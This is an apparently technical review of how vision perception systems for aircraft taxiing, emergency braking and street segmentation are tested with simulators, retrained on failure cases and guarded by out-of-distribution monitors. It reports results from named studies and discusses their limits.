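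A calculation shows how such a reversal can happen. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose a model treats these values as independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the training images fit that distribution exactly. The logarithm of an image's probability density is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared values. That half-sum averages 1,536 for the training images, but 384 for a set of greyer images whose values have the same mean and a variance of 0.25. The model therefore assigns the grey images a far higher probability density than the training images, although the training set contains nothing like them. Something similar may have happened when DAIV passed Sinvad's blurred road scenes, since a blurred image has little detail that an autoencoder could reconstruct wrongly.

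Nalisnick and colleagues suspect that the models they tested capture low-level statistics instead of what a picture shows. They also point out that generative models can detect unfamiliar inputs with other measures or a different training procedure, so their result doesn't rule out every detector built on such a model.

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study when any method could learn to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. They use probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, in which a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough data, almost certainly comes close to the lowest possible error. They find a necessary condition for OOD detection to be learnable, and prove that OOD detection is not learnable in several settings.

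Detecting unfamiliar images is difficult because the training data contain only familiar ones. Suppose each image has a single score, familiar images have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all the images a detector meets are unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar images score between 2 and 3, the best detector accepts everything up to 1 and makes no mistakes. If they score between 0.8 and 1, the best detector rejects that range, which also rejects a fifth of the familiar images and gives an overall error of 10%. Accepting the range would give an error of 50%. The training data are identical in both cases, so adding more of them can't show which rule to use. DAIV's anomaly set amounts to a guess about where the unfamiliar images lie, and the threshold will be poor if the guess is.

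Fang and colleagues note that some of the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice. In the example, a team that knew the two kinds of image never overlap could safely accept everything up to 1. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, also find the earlier theory too pessimistic, given that detectors work reasonably well in practice. When they relax the requirement that one fixed amount of data be enough for every case the theory covers, several of the negative results become positive. They provide an algorithm for each learnable case, but under the relaxed requirement a team may not be able to calculate in advance how many images it needs.

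## An aircraft taxiing camera: failures found in a simulator with stated limits

Engineers who use a simulator can list the conditions it may render beforehand, rather than filter images afterwards. Because the simulator places every object, it can also label each image automatically. In principle, every failure found this way is inside the intended domain and correctly labelled, which leaves only the question of whether retraining on it helps.

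In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tried this on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway on the ground. A neural network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A hand-written controller turns these two numbers into a steering angle. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

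The team used VerifAI, a toolkit that generates tests, runs them in a simulator and records which ones fail. The flight simulator X-Plane rendered the images and calculated the aircraft's motion. Boeing did not at first tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had trained the network on, so they searched for failures without knowing where the training set might have gaps.

### Writing the domain as a program

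The team described the test conditions in Scenic, a programming language in which each line can give a range or a probability instead of a fixed value. The program set these limits:

- The time is between 6 am and 6 pm.
- Two thirds of the tests have no rain and any of six cloud types. The rest have rain, and only clouds that can produce it.
- The aircraft starts up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline, up to 2,000 metres along the runway and at an angle of up to 30°.

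In each test, TaxiNet steered the aircraft for 30 seconds. Because the aircraft could start well away from the centreline, the researchers relaxed Boeing's requirement to give it ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line, after which it had to stay there. They chose the starting ranges so that the aircraft could always do this. They also reran the failures they had found, replacing the network's estimates with the aircraft's true position. The system then met the requirement every time, so the network's estimates had caused all of those failures.

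### From failures to causes

In more than 4,000 random runs, the original TaxiNet met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. To find out why, the team plotted the results against each setting in the program.

TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. The aircraft also veered off the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and hides both the centreline and the edge markings. On clear days, performance fluctuated during the afternoon, although the images were bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it. They repeated the tests with shadows switched off in X-Plane, and the fluctuations disappeared.

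An engineer with high-loss photographs can't run an experiment like this, because nobody can remove the shadow and leave everything else unchanged. The diagnosis also suggests adding training images of clear afternoons with the shadow in various places.

### Broad sampling and extra failures

The team then trained three new networks, each on the same number of images as the original. The first used random draws from the scenario program. The second used a Halton sequence, which spreads samples more evenly than random draws. For the third, the team changed the program to favour the start of the runway and the intersection, where the other networks did worst.

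| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random draws from the program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread draws | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the problem areas | 86% | 0.5% |

Broad sampling, with no emphasis on failures, accounts for 27 of the 31 points gained. Spreading the samples evenly added only one point but greatly reduced runway departures. Over-representing the problem areas added three points and had almost no effect on departures. If each figure comes from about 4,000 runs, the difference between departure rates of 0.6% and 0.5% is about four runs. The three-point gain is too large to be chance variation between test runs, but the paper reports only one network of each kind, and retraining might give a somewhat different result.

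Inside the domain but away from the intersection, the third network tracked the centreline less well than the two trained on broad samples. Its training set was no larger, so extra images of the problem areas left fewer of everything else. The stretch from 400 to 1,200 metres supplied 10% of the images, down from 40%. At the intersection, the aircraft now rarely left the runway but still typically strayed by several metres.

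Fremont and colleagues also tried adding failures to a training set without removing anything. They enlarged the training and validation sets of the network trained on random draws by 20%, then trained it for 20 more passes. When the added images were more random draws, the share of successful runs rose from 82% to 85%. When they came from conditions that an automatic search had identified as likely to cause failures, the share stayed at 82%. When they all showed the intersection, it fell to 73%. All of these images were inside the stated domain, and their labels came from the simulator.

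Too many intersection images can't be the whole explanation. Based on the program's probabilities, the stretch between 1,350 and 1,550 metres supplied about a quarter of the images in both the enlarged training set and the set behind the 86% result. But the 86% network was not trained starting from an earlier network, and its validation set covered the whole scenario evenly. The paper does not test which difference mattered.

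The intersection images may also be hard to learn from. X-Plane provides the aircraft's exact position, but if the markings are hidden, the image may not contain enough information to determine that position. If so, the image is not a valid sample, even though its label is correct.

### When adding failures worked

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, had more success adding failures to the training set. Their generator pastes one to three cars onto a picture of a road. Fourteen numbers set the background, the car models and positions, the brightness, and other features of the image. For each of the 35 backgrounds, a person marks the area where a car may stand and sets how large the car should look at the area's near and far edges.

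The team trained a car detector on 1,500 of these images. On 750 ordinary test images, about 98% of its boxes were correct (precision) and it found about 98% of the cars (recall). They then searched for images on which precision or recall fell below 75%, added 750 of these failures to the training set, and kept others for testing. The table shows results on a mixed set of failures found by four search methods.

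| Images added | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 76% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies | 70% | 81% |
| Failures from a random search | 77% | 88% |
| Failures from an evenly spread search | 80% | 88% |

Retraining did not harm performance on the ordinary test images. Precision and recall stayed above 98% over three rounds of searching and retraining, with different numbers of failures added, and in most cases rose slightly.

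Dreossi and colleagues did not test adding 750 more ordinary images instead of failures. Ordinary images helped more than failures in the TaxiNet study, but they would probably have helped less here, because a targeted search is more useful when failures are rare. A random search found only 103 failures in 10,000 attempts, so 750 random images would have contained about eight. With TaxiNet, 45% of the original runs failed, so a broad sample already included many difficult conditions.

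Some of the first round's gains were lost in the second. After the first round, the best network had a precision of 82% on that round's failures. In the second round, three of the four retrained networks had a precision between 73% and 77% on the same failures, even though the first round's additions were still in the training set. A team that retrains repeatedly therefore has to keep testing on old failures.

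Each search also took longer than the last. The first three took 6, 14 and 26 hours, and the team stopped the fourth after more than 50. Dreossi and colleagues regard the increasing search times as an informal sign of growing assurance. That assurance covers only pictures the generator can make, so it doesn't extend to a lorry or a cyclist.

### Learning the limits from real failures

An engineer chose the ranges in both of these studies. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) instead presents a method, SEDE, that derives the ranges from real photographs on which the network failed. The researchers tested SEDE with IEE, which makes sensors for car interiors. Two of the networks they tested classify the direction of a person's head, and a third locates 27 points on a face.

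SEDE first groups the failed photographs by which neurons contributed most to the wrong output. For each group, a genetic algorithm searches the simulator's settings, such as head angle and lamp position, for rendered faces that belong to the same group. The algorithm collects a varied set of faces that the network gets wrong and, for each one, a very similar face that the network gets right. A rule-learning program compares the two sets and produces the ranges of settings in which the network fails, such as a head turned by more than about 50°. The simulator then renders 50 new images per group within those ranges for retraining.

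The team measured accuracy on real photographs before and after retraining. For comparison, it also retrained the networks on the same number of random simulator images.

| Network | Before | After random images | After SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a face | 80.1% | 77.4% | 86.1% |
| Head direction, simpler simulator | 51.7% | 44.3% | 56.2% |
| Head direction, more detailed simulator | 51.0% | 55.6% | 69.7% |

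Retraining with random simulator images made two of the three networks worse, although the images had correct labels and showed ordinary head positions. Fahmy and colleagues suspect that the simpler simulator rarely produces difficult faces, so random images from it fill the training set with easy ones. Every retraining run also discarded 95% of the original simulator images, which may have contributed to the worse results.

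SEDE's gains may be smaller on photographs of other people. The team took the failed photographs that guided the search from the test set, and also used accuracy on that set to choose the best of every three retrained networks. For head direction, the test set was 500 photographs of one person. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for a driving model that learns from simulated pedestrians stepping out from behind obstacles. It keeps separate pools of events for training, development and a sealed final test, and the development and test pools stay fixed throughout retraining.

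The simulator also limits which causes SEDE can find. The team set aside five of the 31 groups of failures because the search did not find suitable images for them. The cause in one group may have been jewellery, which the simulator cannot render.

### Choosing images by their consequences

All of these methods count an image or a run as a failure, but an error on one image doesn't necessarily endanger the aircraft. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) studied TaxiNet on several runways, including at night. From some positions, the network's estimate was far off but the aircraft recovered, while from others the estimate was nearly right at first but the aircraft later left the runway. Ranking images by loss would put the harmless errors first. Chakraborty and colleagues instead calculate which starting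 positions eventually lead off the runway, and retrain on images from those positions.

Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, turn consequences into a sampling weight. Their example is a camera that looks for other aircraft so that a controller can climb or descend to avoid them. They define ρ(*s*, ε) as the expected future cost of making perception error ε in situation *s*, given how the controller will react and what errors are likely later. The weight of a situation is

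*w*(*s*) = max over ε of ρ(*s*, ε) − ρ(*s*, 0)

The weight of a situation is the expected cost after the worst error minus the expected cost after no error. The cost is 150 minus the vertical distance in metres between the two aircraft when they pass. If another aircraft is two seconds away at the same height, the expected cost is about 150 whether or not the camera detects it, so the weight is zero. If an aircraft is 15 seconds away and missing it now raises the expected cost from 60 to 90, the weight is 30. The method draws training images in proportion to these weights, so it favours situations with just enough time to act.

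The test used 1,000 simulated encounters, each of which would end in a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft manoeuvred. Detectors trained on the weighted images had 33% fewer near-collisions than those trained on images from evenly spread positions. Adding a risk term to the loss as well brought the reduction to 37%. On ordinary test images, the weighted data changed precision only from 0.78 to 0.77 and recall from 0.38 to 0.39, so the improvement would not have been visible in these usual measures.

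Part of the 33% may come from a closer match between the training images and the test encounters, rather than from the weighting. The weighted training images showed aircraft approaching nearly head-on, with the same ranges of speed and heading as the test encounters, while the baseline images showed aircraft pointing in any direction. A comparison set with the same encounters but no weights would separate the two effects.

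### What the stated limits leave open

A program guarantees only that an image is within its written limits, which can be too narrow or too wide. The TaxiNet program covered one runway in daylight. Chakraborty and colleagues found that yellow lines on another runway caused the network to make errors, a failure that no search of the first runway could reveal. An aircraft that meets Boeing's requirement never gets 8 metres from the centreline, so some failures in the 4,000 runs began in positions that a working system should not reach.

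Settings that are reasonable one at a time can also be impossible together. Fremont and colleagues had to explicitly rule out rain from a clear sky. For *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of runways as seen from landing aircraft, using three virtual globes and two flight simulators. Every camera position was within the stated ranges, but some were inside a hillside or below the ground. The team discarded the pictures from those positions, along with any in which the runway markings were missing or badly degraded, leaving about 110,000 of the roughly 150,000 images planned.

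Automatic labels needed checking too. The same coordinates can point to slightly different places in different image sources, and an error of a few metres at a runway corner makes a label useless. Bougacha and colleagues therefore measured the runway corners separately in each source.

Sometimes the limits of the image generator help determine the operational design domain (ODD). *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) defines the ODD of a landing system partly by what its image generator can produce. *LARD 2.0* keeps to good weather partly because some of its sources can't render anything else. An image from such a generator is inside the ODD by definition, but that is little evidence that the ODD covers the conditions in which an airline would want to land.

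Bougacha and colleagues also tested what happens just outside the boundary. Their ODD requires the aircraft to be within a narrow cone leading to the runway. At a large airport, one picture may show two runways, with the aircraft inside the cone for one and slightly outside it for the other. The team trained one detector to find only the first kind of runway and another to find both. On runways inside the ODD, mean average precision was 69.7 for the first detector and 62.7 for the second. Most of this gap came from the scoring rule, which counts every runway found outside the ODD as a false alarm. With a score that does not penalise these detections, the second detector was slightly ahead, at 69.8 against 68.8. It also found 95% of the runways just outside the boundary, compared with 57% for the first.

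### From the simulator to the camera

The TaxiNet, car-detector and collision-avoidance results all come from generated images. Dreossi and colleagues used generated images so that training and test images would come from the same source. A rendered image can be inside the ODD and still be OOD relative to real camera images, so a repair that works in the simulator may not work on the aircraft.

*LARD 2.0* gives some reason for concern about X-Plane, which also supplied the images for TaxiNet and the collision-avoidance study. A runway detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources. Training on all five gave the best average result. The comparison shows that a detector can depend on one simulator's style, but it doesn't measure how well training on any of the sources transfers to real flight, because none of them is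 a real camera.

SEDE's head-direction networks performed very differently on simulated and real images. After training on both kinds, the network that used the simpler simulator was right on 87% of simulated test images and 52% of real ones. Some of this gap may exist because the real test photographs showed a person the network had never seen. The network for points on a face did better on real images (80%) than on simulated ones (43%). It had trained on 6,000 real photographs, compared with 476 for head direction.

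Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in their paper on *PASS*, a simulator for runway approaches, argue that even when simulated images look realistic, developers still have to measure how they differ from real ones. They propose a score for whether a simulated airport scene resembles real scenes of the same type, such as coastal or desert airports, more than those of other types. They do not present the score as a safety threshold, and they note that testing the same perception system on both simulated and real images gives more direct evidence of usefulness.

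*FalconGym* (2025) describes a small drone whose perception system was trained entirely on images from a photorealistic simulator and was nearly as accurate in the real world. Its average position error was 26 cm in the simulator and 27.3 cm in real flight. However, the simulator reproduced the tracks the drone flew on, which is much easier than representing every runway and kind of weather an aircraft might encounter.

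*FalconWing* (2025) directly compares real and simulated landings of a small, camera-guided indoor aircraft. The team made ten real landings, with powder on the landing gear to mark where the wheels touched down, then replayed each one in the simulator from the same starting state. A team could test a repair to TaxiNet in the same way, by running the old and new networks on real recordings of the intersection or the afternoon shadow, and on ordinary stretches of runway to check whether anything had got worse.

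## Rejecting outside images, or training on them as unknown

So far, every image added for retraining has had an ordinary label, such as "pedestrian" or a position on the runway. A team can also leave outside images out of the training set and use a runtime monitor to reject such images, or it can train the network to be uncertain about them.

### A pedestrian brake with a small domain

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. They published it with a complete safety case for its machine-learning component, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that the component is safe enough for its stated use. They kept the domain very small so that the argument could be complete. The car drives on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic.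 There is at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

The team's data requirements follow from this domain. Every training image must show a road environment that matches it, which excludes heavy snowfall, for example. Within the domain, the images must cover every viewing angle of an upright pedestrian, crossing distances from 10 to 100 metres, and people who are partly hidden. Each bounding box must contain the whole pedestrian and be no more than 10% too large in any dimension.

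The simulator's spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders stand in for unfamiliar objects that could turn up on the road. The team added some pictures of cylinders to the training data without bounding boxes, so that the detector would treat the cylinders as background. These pictures made up only 0.23% of the images, but the team found them essential for teaching the detector to tell people from shapes. Even a system that keeps its training data strictly inside the domain may therefore need some examples of what to ignore.

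In 2024, after SMIRK, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Under it, developers should derive their data requirements from the system's safety requirements, as the SMIRK team did. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks in a 2024 concept paper for systems that check whether their inputs are within the limits for which performance is guaranteed, and alert users when they are not. Developers who must detect outside inputs still have to decide whether to use outside images in training the detector or the monitor.

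### What SMIRK does with a rejected image

When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car will reach within four seconds, the detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, the monitor crops the image around the detected pedestrian and rejects the object if an autoencoder's reconstruction error for the crop is too high. A few simple rules also reject implausible results, such as a flying pedestrian. SMIRK brakes only if the object passes all these checks.

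SMIRK therefore does not brake for a rejected image. The team chose this response after comparing two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, but if SMIRK brakes hard for no reason, the driver can do nothing about it. This argument depends on an attentive driver, so it doesn't apply to a driverless car.

The monitor receives only images in which the detector has already found a pedestrian, so it can cancel braking but cannot start it. If the detector misses a pedestrian in the snow, the monitor never receives the image.

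The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. It showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone in the road barely changed the error because the background made up most of the picture. Using only the crop solved that problem. The final monitor therefore checks whether the object resembles its training data, not whether the car has left its domain. It does not run on objects closer than 10 metres, where it was unreliable.

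### What the monitor cost

The simulator had eight human figures. The team used three for training, two for tests during development, and the remaining three for a final verification by engineers who had not helped build the model. The table shows results for objects within 80 metres.

| Test data | False positives, detector alone | False positives with monitor | Missed pedestrians, detector alone | Missed pedestrians with monitor |
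|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development tests (105,588 images) | 444 | 13 | 173 | 193 |
| Final verification (158,066 images) | 330 | 23 | 210 | 2,972 |

The monitor removed nearly all the false positives in the development tests and lost only 20 detections, but it increased the number of missed pedestrians 14-fold in the final verification.

The verification data contained three pedestrian figures. Over all distances, the monitor added 13 misses for a woman in business clothes, 203 for a child and 2,546 for a male construction worker, who accounts for 92% of the increase. His work clothes may have looked too different from anything the three training figures wore. But the team lists male road workers among the people SMIRK is expected to encounter, so he is inside the domain even though he is out-of-distribution.

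SMIRK still met its requirements. The monitor raised the share of pedestrians missed within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, but the team allowed up to 7%. The limit on false positives was 0.1% of images within 80 metres. The detector alone exceeded this limit at 0.21%, and the monitor reduced the rate to 0.015%.

Whether the monitor helps overall depends on how often a pedestrian is present. About half of the detector's 330 false positives were pyramids. The rest were children whose boxes fitted too poorly to count as correct, and braking for them would have been right. The monitor therefore prevented roughly 165 false alarms but lost 2,762 detections. False alarms would matter more on a real country road than these counts suggest, because 97% of the test images showed a pedestrian, while such a road is empty most of the time.

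SMIRK also keeps treating an object as an anomaly once it has rejected it, so a single rejection in an early frame can prevent it from braking for a real person. This did not happen in the tests of the whole system. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, four of which involved the construction worker. Two still ended in a collision because the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK did not brake in any of 13 scenarios with plain shapes.

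### Training a network to be unsure

A separate monitor is unnecessary if the network's own output shows that it does not recognise something. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because it rewards only confident answers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced Outlier Exposure in 2019, and Berend used it to score images. This method trains the network to spread its probability evenly over all classes when the input is an outlier, an image from an unrelated collection.

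Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, apply this idea to networks that assign one of 19 classes to every pixel of a street scene. Their training objective is

*L* = (1 − λ) × average of ℓ_in + λ × average of ℓ_out

For a pixel from an ordinary street image, ℓ_in is the usual cross-entropy, −ln *f*_y, where *f*_y is the probability given to the correct class. For a pixel from an outlier image, the loss has no correct class and averages over all *q* classes:

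ℓ_out = −(1/*q*) × (ln *f*_1 + ln *f*_2 + … + ln *f*_q)

The loss ℓ_out is smallest when every class gets probability 1/*q*, which also maximizes entropy. With 19 classes, the minimum is ln 19, or about 2.9. If the network instead gives one class 99% and divides the rest evenly, ℓ_out is about 7.1. The number λ sets how much the outliers count.

The street images came from Cityscapes and the outliers from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The team mixed whole COCO images into the training data, about one for every ten street images, rather than pasting objects into street scenes. They started with an already capable network, DeepLabv3+, and trained it for four more passes through the street images with λ = 0.9. Each pass used 297 randomly chosen outliers, so training used at most 1,188 of the 46,751 available.

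The method flags a pixel as unknown if its entropy is above a threshold. The team tested it on LostAndFound, which contains real obstacles on roads, and on 30 Fishyscapes images with objects pasted into street scenes. The table shows the percentage of ordinary pixels wrongly flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unknown pixels. It also shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and close to 0 for random guessing on these data. The last column shows the average overlap between predicted and true regions on ordinary Cityscapes images.

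| Network and test set | Ordinary pixels wrongly flagged | Area under the curve | Overlap on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, LostAndFound | 35% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.76 | 90% → 89% |
| DeepLabv3+, Fishyscapes | 18% → 5% | 0.28 → 0.81 | 90% → 89% |
| DualGCNNet, LostAndFound | 30% → 12% | 0.36 → 0.51 | 80% → 76% |
| DualGCNNet, Fishyscapes | 46% → 21% | 0.07 → 0.38 | 80% → 76% |

DeepLabv3+ lost one point of ordinary performance, and DualGCNNet, a weaker network, lost four, even though its training gave outliers a much lower weight (λ = 0.25). The method may therefore noticeably reduce ordinary performance on weaker networks. The average can also hide a larger loss in one class, since a 19-point fall for "person" alone would lower the average over 19 classes by only one point.

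Flagging 9% of ordinary pixels still produces far too many false alarms. Unknown objects cover only 0.7% of the pixels in LostAndFound, so at this setting about 93% of the flagged pixels would be ordinary. Chan and colleagues therefore add a second step that groups neighbouring flagged pixels into segments and uses logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to judge from each segment's size, shape and uncertainty whether it is an unknown object.

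They report that the two steps together cut the number of errors on LostAndFound by 52% compared with the original network. Their detailed results show how much each step contributed. Each row below uses the best threshold among those the team considered harmless to ordinary performance.

| Method | False alarms | Missed objects | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 158 | 1,084 | 1,242 |
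| Retraining on outliers only | 327 | 613 | 940 |
| Filtering segments only | 412 | 302 | 714 |
| Both | 290 | 308 | 598 |

Filtering alone achieved most of the improvement, without any change to the network. But the filter was trained on other segments in the same test set, so its training data included labelled unknown objects on similar roads. It may work less well elsewhere.

### Outliers that look like the domain

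Labelling an image as unknown can harm the network if the image resembles something it should recognise. Chan and colleagues removed every COCO image that contained a Cityscapes class, such as a person, a car or a traffic light.

If some objects in the outlier set look exactly like a street pedestrian to the network, it must give the same output for both, and a compromise minimizes the total loss. With λ = 0.9 and 19 classes, if this appearance is equally common in the two sets, the loss is lowest when the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of only 15%. If the appearance is a tenth as common among the outliers, that probability is 55%, and the entropy is 67% of its maximum. Chan and colleagues got their best results by flagging everything with entropy above 30% of the maximum, so the network would report real pedestrians of this kind as unknown. If the appearance is a hundredth as common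 among the outliers, the probability rises to 92% and the entropy drops to 17%, below the threshold.

Removing the overlapping classes is easy for photographs with reliable labels but much harder for generated failures. A distorted figure with one leg has no valid label, but it still looks mostly like a real pedestrian. Training on many such figures as "unknown" could make the network less confident at detecting people who are partly hidden or walk with crutches. The problem is clearer with the snowy street. If the car is meant to work in snow, labelling the picture as unknown trains the network to reject a scene it needs to recognise.

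Outliers also need to be varied. Earlier researchers had used the unlabelled objects in Cityscapes itself, but Chan and colleagues found that these were not diverse enough and that networks trained on them failed to recognise unknown objects in other datasets.

Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), a method from 2022, avoids collecting outliers. It fits a normal distribution to the network's internal features for each class, draws artificial points from the least likely region of that distribution, and trains the network to tell them from real features. It generates no images, so nobody has to check that synthetic images are valid. The overlap problem remains, however. If the artificial points come from the least likely 1% of the pedestrian distribution, and that distribution fits perfectly, then 1% of real pedestrians are in that region too, and SMIRK's construction worker might well be one of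 them.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss many of a network's mistakes. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a runtime monitor should be judged by whether it rejects the network's wrong answers. The paper calls this out-of-model-scope detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right. Unlike the training distribution, the scope depends on the particular network, so retraining changes it.

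The team simulated a monitor that always correctly identifies whether an image is out-of-distribution. They tested it in 54 scenarios, using two networks and 27 sets of images with new classes, altered appearance or adversarial changes. Images of new classes should have favoured the monitor, because every answer the network gave about them was wrong by definition. Yet in most of these scenarios the monitor missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. The monitor did considerably worse on altered and adversarial images.

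One of their examples shows both kinds of failure. A network classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and 80.4% after the team brightened them moderately. If the network receives equal numbers of each and the monitor rejects all the brightened ones, the monitor catches 76% of the errors, but four out of five of the answers it discards are correct.

The share of errors caught also depends on how common unfamiliar images are, and they are usually much rarer on the road than in a benchmark. If a network is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on every image of a new class, a perfect detector of new classes catches 95% of all errors when there are 10,000 images of each kind. It catches only 17% when there are 10,000 familiar images and 100 new ones.

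Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether they counted the network's errors or unfamiliar images. Outside-the-Box was clearly the most cautious when they counted errors, but not when they counted unfamiliar images. For each class, this monitor draws the smallest box that contains the internal features of the training images, and rejects anything outside it. A few strange training images can make the box much larger. When the team left out training images that the network itself misclassified, a simple version of the monitor caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, while rejecting almost no additional correct answers. High-loss images can therefore be poor training data for a monitor even if they are useful for the network.

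A monitor that works with one network can fail with another. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, tested three monitors on four networks trained on the same photographs. One test used images of pure noise, which should be easy to spot. They measured how often a monitor rated a noise image as more suspicious than a photograph, so guessing would score 50%. The monitor ODIN scored 99.8% with one network and 5.5% with another, which was nearly always more confident about noise than about real photographs. A team that retrains its network should therefore test the monitor again.

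### What the car does next

A monitor also needs a rejection threshold. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, reject individual pixels in street scenes when the network's output is too far from its typical output for the predicted class. This greatly reduced errors among the remaining pixels, even on images from other cities and cameras, but left more of each image unlabelled. As an example of a safety requirement, they propose an error of at most 15% with at least half of the pixels labelled. They count a new dataset as in-distribution if some threshold meets both conditions, so their definition depends on performance.

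If the system discards an uncertain label, the object is still there and the vehicle still has to respond safely. Ferreira and colleagues point out that most studies of monitors do not examine what the vehicle should do after an alarm. The usual choices are to hand control to a driver or to brake hard. Handing over is dangerous when the driver must react quickly. At 70 km/h, a car covers about 78 metres in the four seconds that SMIRK allows, and a driver who has not been watching would have to understand the scene within that distance. Braking hard may be unsafe on a motorway with traffic close behind.

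The safer options need a second source of information, such as another sensor to confirm that something solid is ahead or a higher-resolution camera for the doubtful part of the scene. A network that cannot determine whether an object is a car or a truck could report "vehicle", which may be all the planner needs. However, a laser scanner can measure the distance to an object but may not be able to distinguish a person from a moving car, and a vehicle that stopped for every object it sensed would hardly be usable.

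### Predicting missed people directly

Developers can also use failure cases to train the monitor instead of the detector. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, run a standard object detector, YOLOv8, on labelled COCO photographs and mark an image as unsafe if the detector missed at least one person. They leave the detector unchanged and train a separate network to predict this mark. Unlike SMIRK's monitor, this network also examines images in which the detector found nobody.

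The monitor compares two descriptions of the same image, one from the detector's internal features and one from DINO, a general-purpose network trained on unlabeled images. It reduces each description to a vector of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two vectors. Training makes the angle small when the detector finds everyone in the image and large when it misses someone.

The team set the monitor's threshold to reject 5% of the safe images. On ordinary COCO photographs, the detector found 64.3% of people overall and 84.5% of those in the images the monitor accepted. Three methods that look for unfamiliar inputs raised the figure only to between 65.1% and 65.5%. Guérin and colleagues would predict this small gain, since most of these failures occurred on familiar kinds of image.

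The monitor's advantage was much smaller on unfamiliar images. Across six sets of drawings, paintings, tattoos, handmade objects and bad-weather photographs, the detector found an average of 29.1% of people without a monitor and 34.2% with one. The best of the methods for unfamiliar inputs reached 32.8%. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for these new kinds of image too, but its results table contradicts this. On the bad-weather photographs, the most relevant set for driving, the figure rose from 66.1% to 71.4% with the monitor.

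The 84.5% leaves out everyone in the rejected images, and the detector's output stays the same, so the figure doesn't mean that the car finds more people. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that marking an image as unsafe after a single miss may be too coarse. An image with ten people has ten chances of a miss, so the monitor may learn to reject images of crowds, but a car needs perception at a busy crossing. Running DINO alongside the detector also takes time, which the team hasn't measured yet.

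### Turning unknown objects into new classes

Rejected images can be added to the training set later. According to Ferreira and colleagues, it is common practice in industry to store large numbers of frames during operation, label them afterwards and retrain. This may be necessary for new kinds of objects, such as electric scooters. A network can treat the first few as unknown, but once they are common in traffic, the car needs to recognise them and predict how they move.

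For a network trained with Outlier Exposure, this creates extra work. If its outliers included scooters, it has learned to be uncertain about them, and the team must repeat that part of the training whenever it adds a class. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Adaptive Neural Networks for Intelligent Data-Driven Development*, propose a design that avoids this. A separate module, also trained on examples of unknown objects, estimates how likely a pixel's features are under an "unknown" distribution and under a "known" one. The score for being unknown is

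ln( *p*_unknown / max(*p*_known, *p*_class) )

Here, *p*_class measures how well the pixel fits its best-matching class, including any class added later. Once a pixel fits a new "scooter" class well, the denominator grows and the score drops, so the system stops reporting scooters as unknown without any change to the module.

A person decides which unknown objects should get a class. The software then searches the stored detections for similar ones, using either a written description or an example picture. With example pictures, the best match was correct about 80% of the time on one dataset and 63% on the other. With written descriptions, it was correct 68% and 65% of the time, respectively. Unless someone checks the matches, many would enter the training set with the wrong label.

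Shoeb and colleagues freeze the existing network and train a small additional part to learn the new class, because certification may restrict changes to a network that has already passed its safety checks. The training also includes a term that keeps the features of new classes apart from those of old ones, since the network could otherwise assign pixels from an existing class to a new one.

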